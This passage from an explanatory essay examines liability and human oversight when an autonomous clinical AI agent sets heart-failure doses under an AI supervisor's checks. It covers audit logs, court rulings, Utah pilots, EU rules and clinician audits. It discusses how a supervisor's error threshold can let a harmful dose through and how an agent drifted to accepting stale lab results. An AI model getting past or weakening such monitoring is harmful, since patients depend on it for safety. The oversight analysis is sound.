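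ARPA-H also requires the supervisor to keep comprehensive audit logs. From the aggregated data that regulators receive, the FDA could see that an agent had begun to accept old potassium results, but not what went wrong in one woman's case. Only the hospital's identifiable records could show that, and outside auditors would need access to them. The hospital has a reason to be reluctant to share them, because they could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose the supervisor estimated a 2.9 percent chance of an error in the woman's prescription and passed it because the threshold was 3 percent. Her lawyer would want that estimate, and a cautious developer might prefer not to store it. The FDA or the purchase contract should therefore specify what the supervisor must record before anyone is harmed.

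### When both agents approve a harmful dose

Suppose both agents approve 25 mg, nobody orders a blood test, and the woman reaches the emergency department with dangerously high potassium. She might sue the clinical agent's company, the hospital, the doctor who prescribed the agent to her, or Stanford.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had left many such claims open for devices cleared as equivalent to older ones. Whether an injured patient can sue a company may therefore depend on which route the company took through the FDA. Stanford should not expect the same protection from tool qualification, because it is not market authorisation.

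Other established rules are harder to apply to autonomous agents. Manufacturers can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters, but that rule depends on the doctor making the decision. In a malpractice claim, a patient must show that a clinician fell below the accepted standard of care, and no accepted standard exists yet for prescribing an autonomous agent and letting it set the doses. With two systems, each developer can also blame the other, as in the earlier case of the changed potassium limit.

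Utah's pilots have not settled who is accountable when a clinical AI harms a patient. Michelle Mello of Stanford finds Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if its AI injures patients, TechTarget reports. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes them. This meets the pharmacy's paperwork requirements, but it could leave the clinician answering for a decision she never saw. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the state's side of these agreements as a promise not to enforce certain laws on licensing, pharmacy and telehealth. That promise does not by itself decide a patient's claim for damages.

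Europe has gone further in legislation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient there would still have to identify whether the clinical agent or its supervisor was defective, or argue that both were.

In the United States, contracts could fill much of the gap before courts do. The clinical agent's company is best placed to prevent the agent's errors, so it could accept first responsibility for them and carry enough insurance to cover claims. Stanford could be liable when its supervisor misses an error it was certified to catch. If Stanford paid for every missed error and nothing for false alarms, it would have the supervisor flag almost everything, so the contract should also limit false alarms.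 The hospital would be responsible for what it controls, including the thresholds, the staff who review flags and any decision to switch the supervisor off. No law requires this division, and if two companies rent the same foundation model, its developer may have disclaimed liability to both.

### What people still have to do

Clinicians have to decide the escalated cases. They must be able to order a blood test, phone the patient and reject the proposal without asking the company. g-AMIE's overseers lacked some of these powers and thought this limited them.

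Clinicians also have to audit a random sample of the actions that the supervisor passed. These clinicians should not work for the developer of either the agent or the supervisor, and someone outside the hospital's management should see the results. At 10,000 actions a week, the escalated cases and the audit together take about 72 hours a week, or two full-time clinicians. A hospital that cannot spare two clinicians for this work isn't ready to let the agent act alone.

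The third job is to write the rules that both agents follow. Doctors and pharmacists can settle how recent a potassium result must be before a dose increase, but they need patients and managers to help decide how many missed errors are acceptable in return for wider access to treatment. A rate of 15 serious errors per 10,000 actions may be an improvement on current care in a county with no cardiologist, but worse than current care in a city with a good heart failure clinic. A named, licensed person should approve the acceptable number of missed errors, and approve it again whenever either agent changes.
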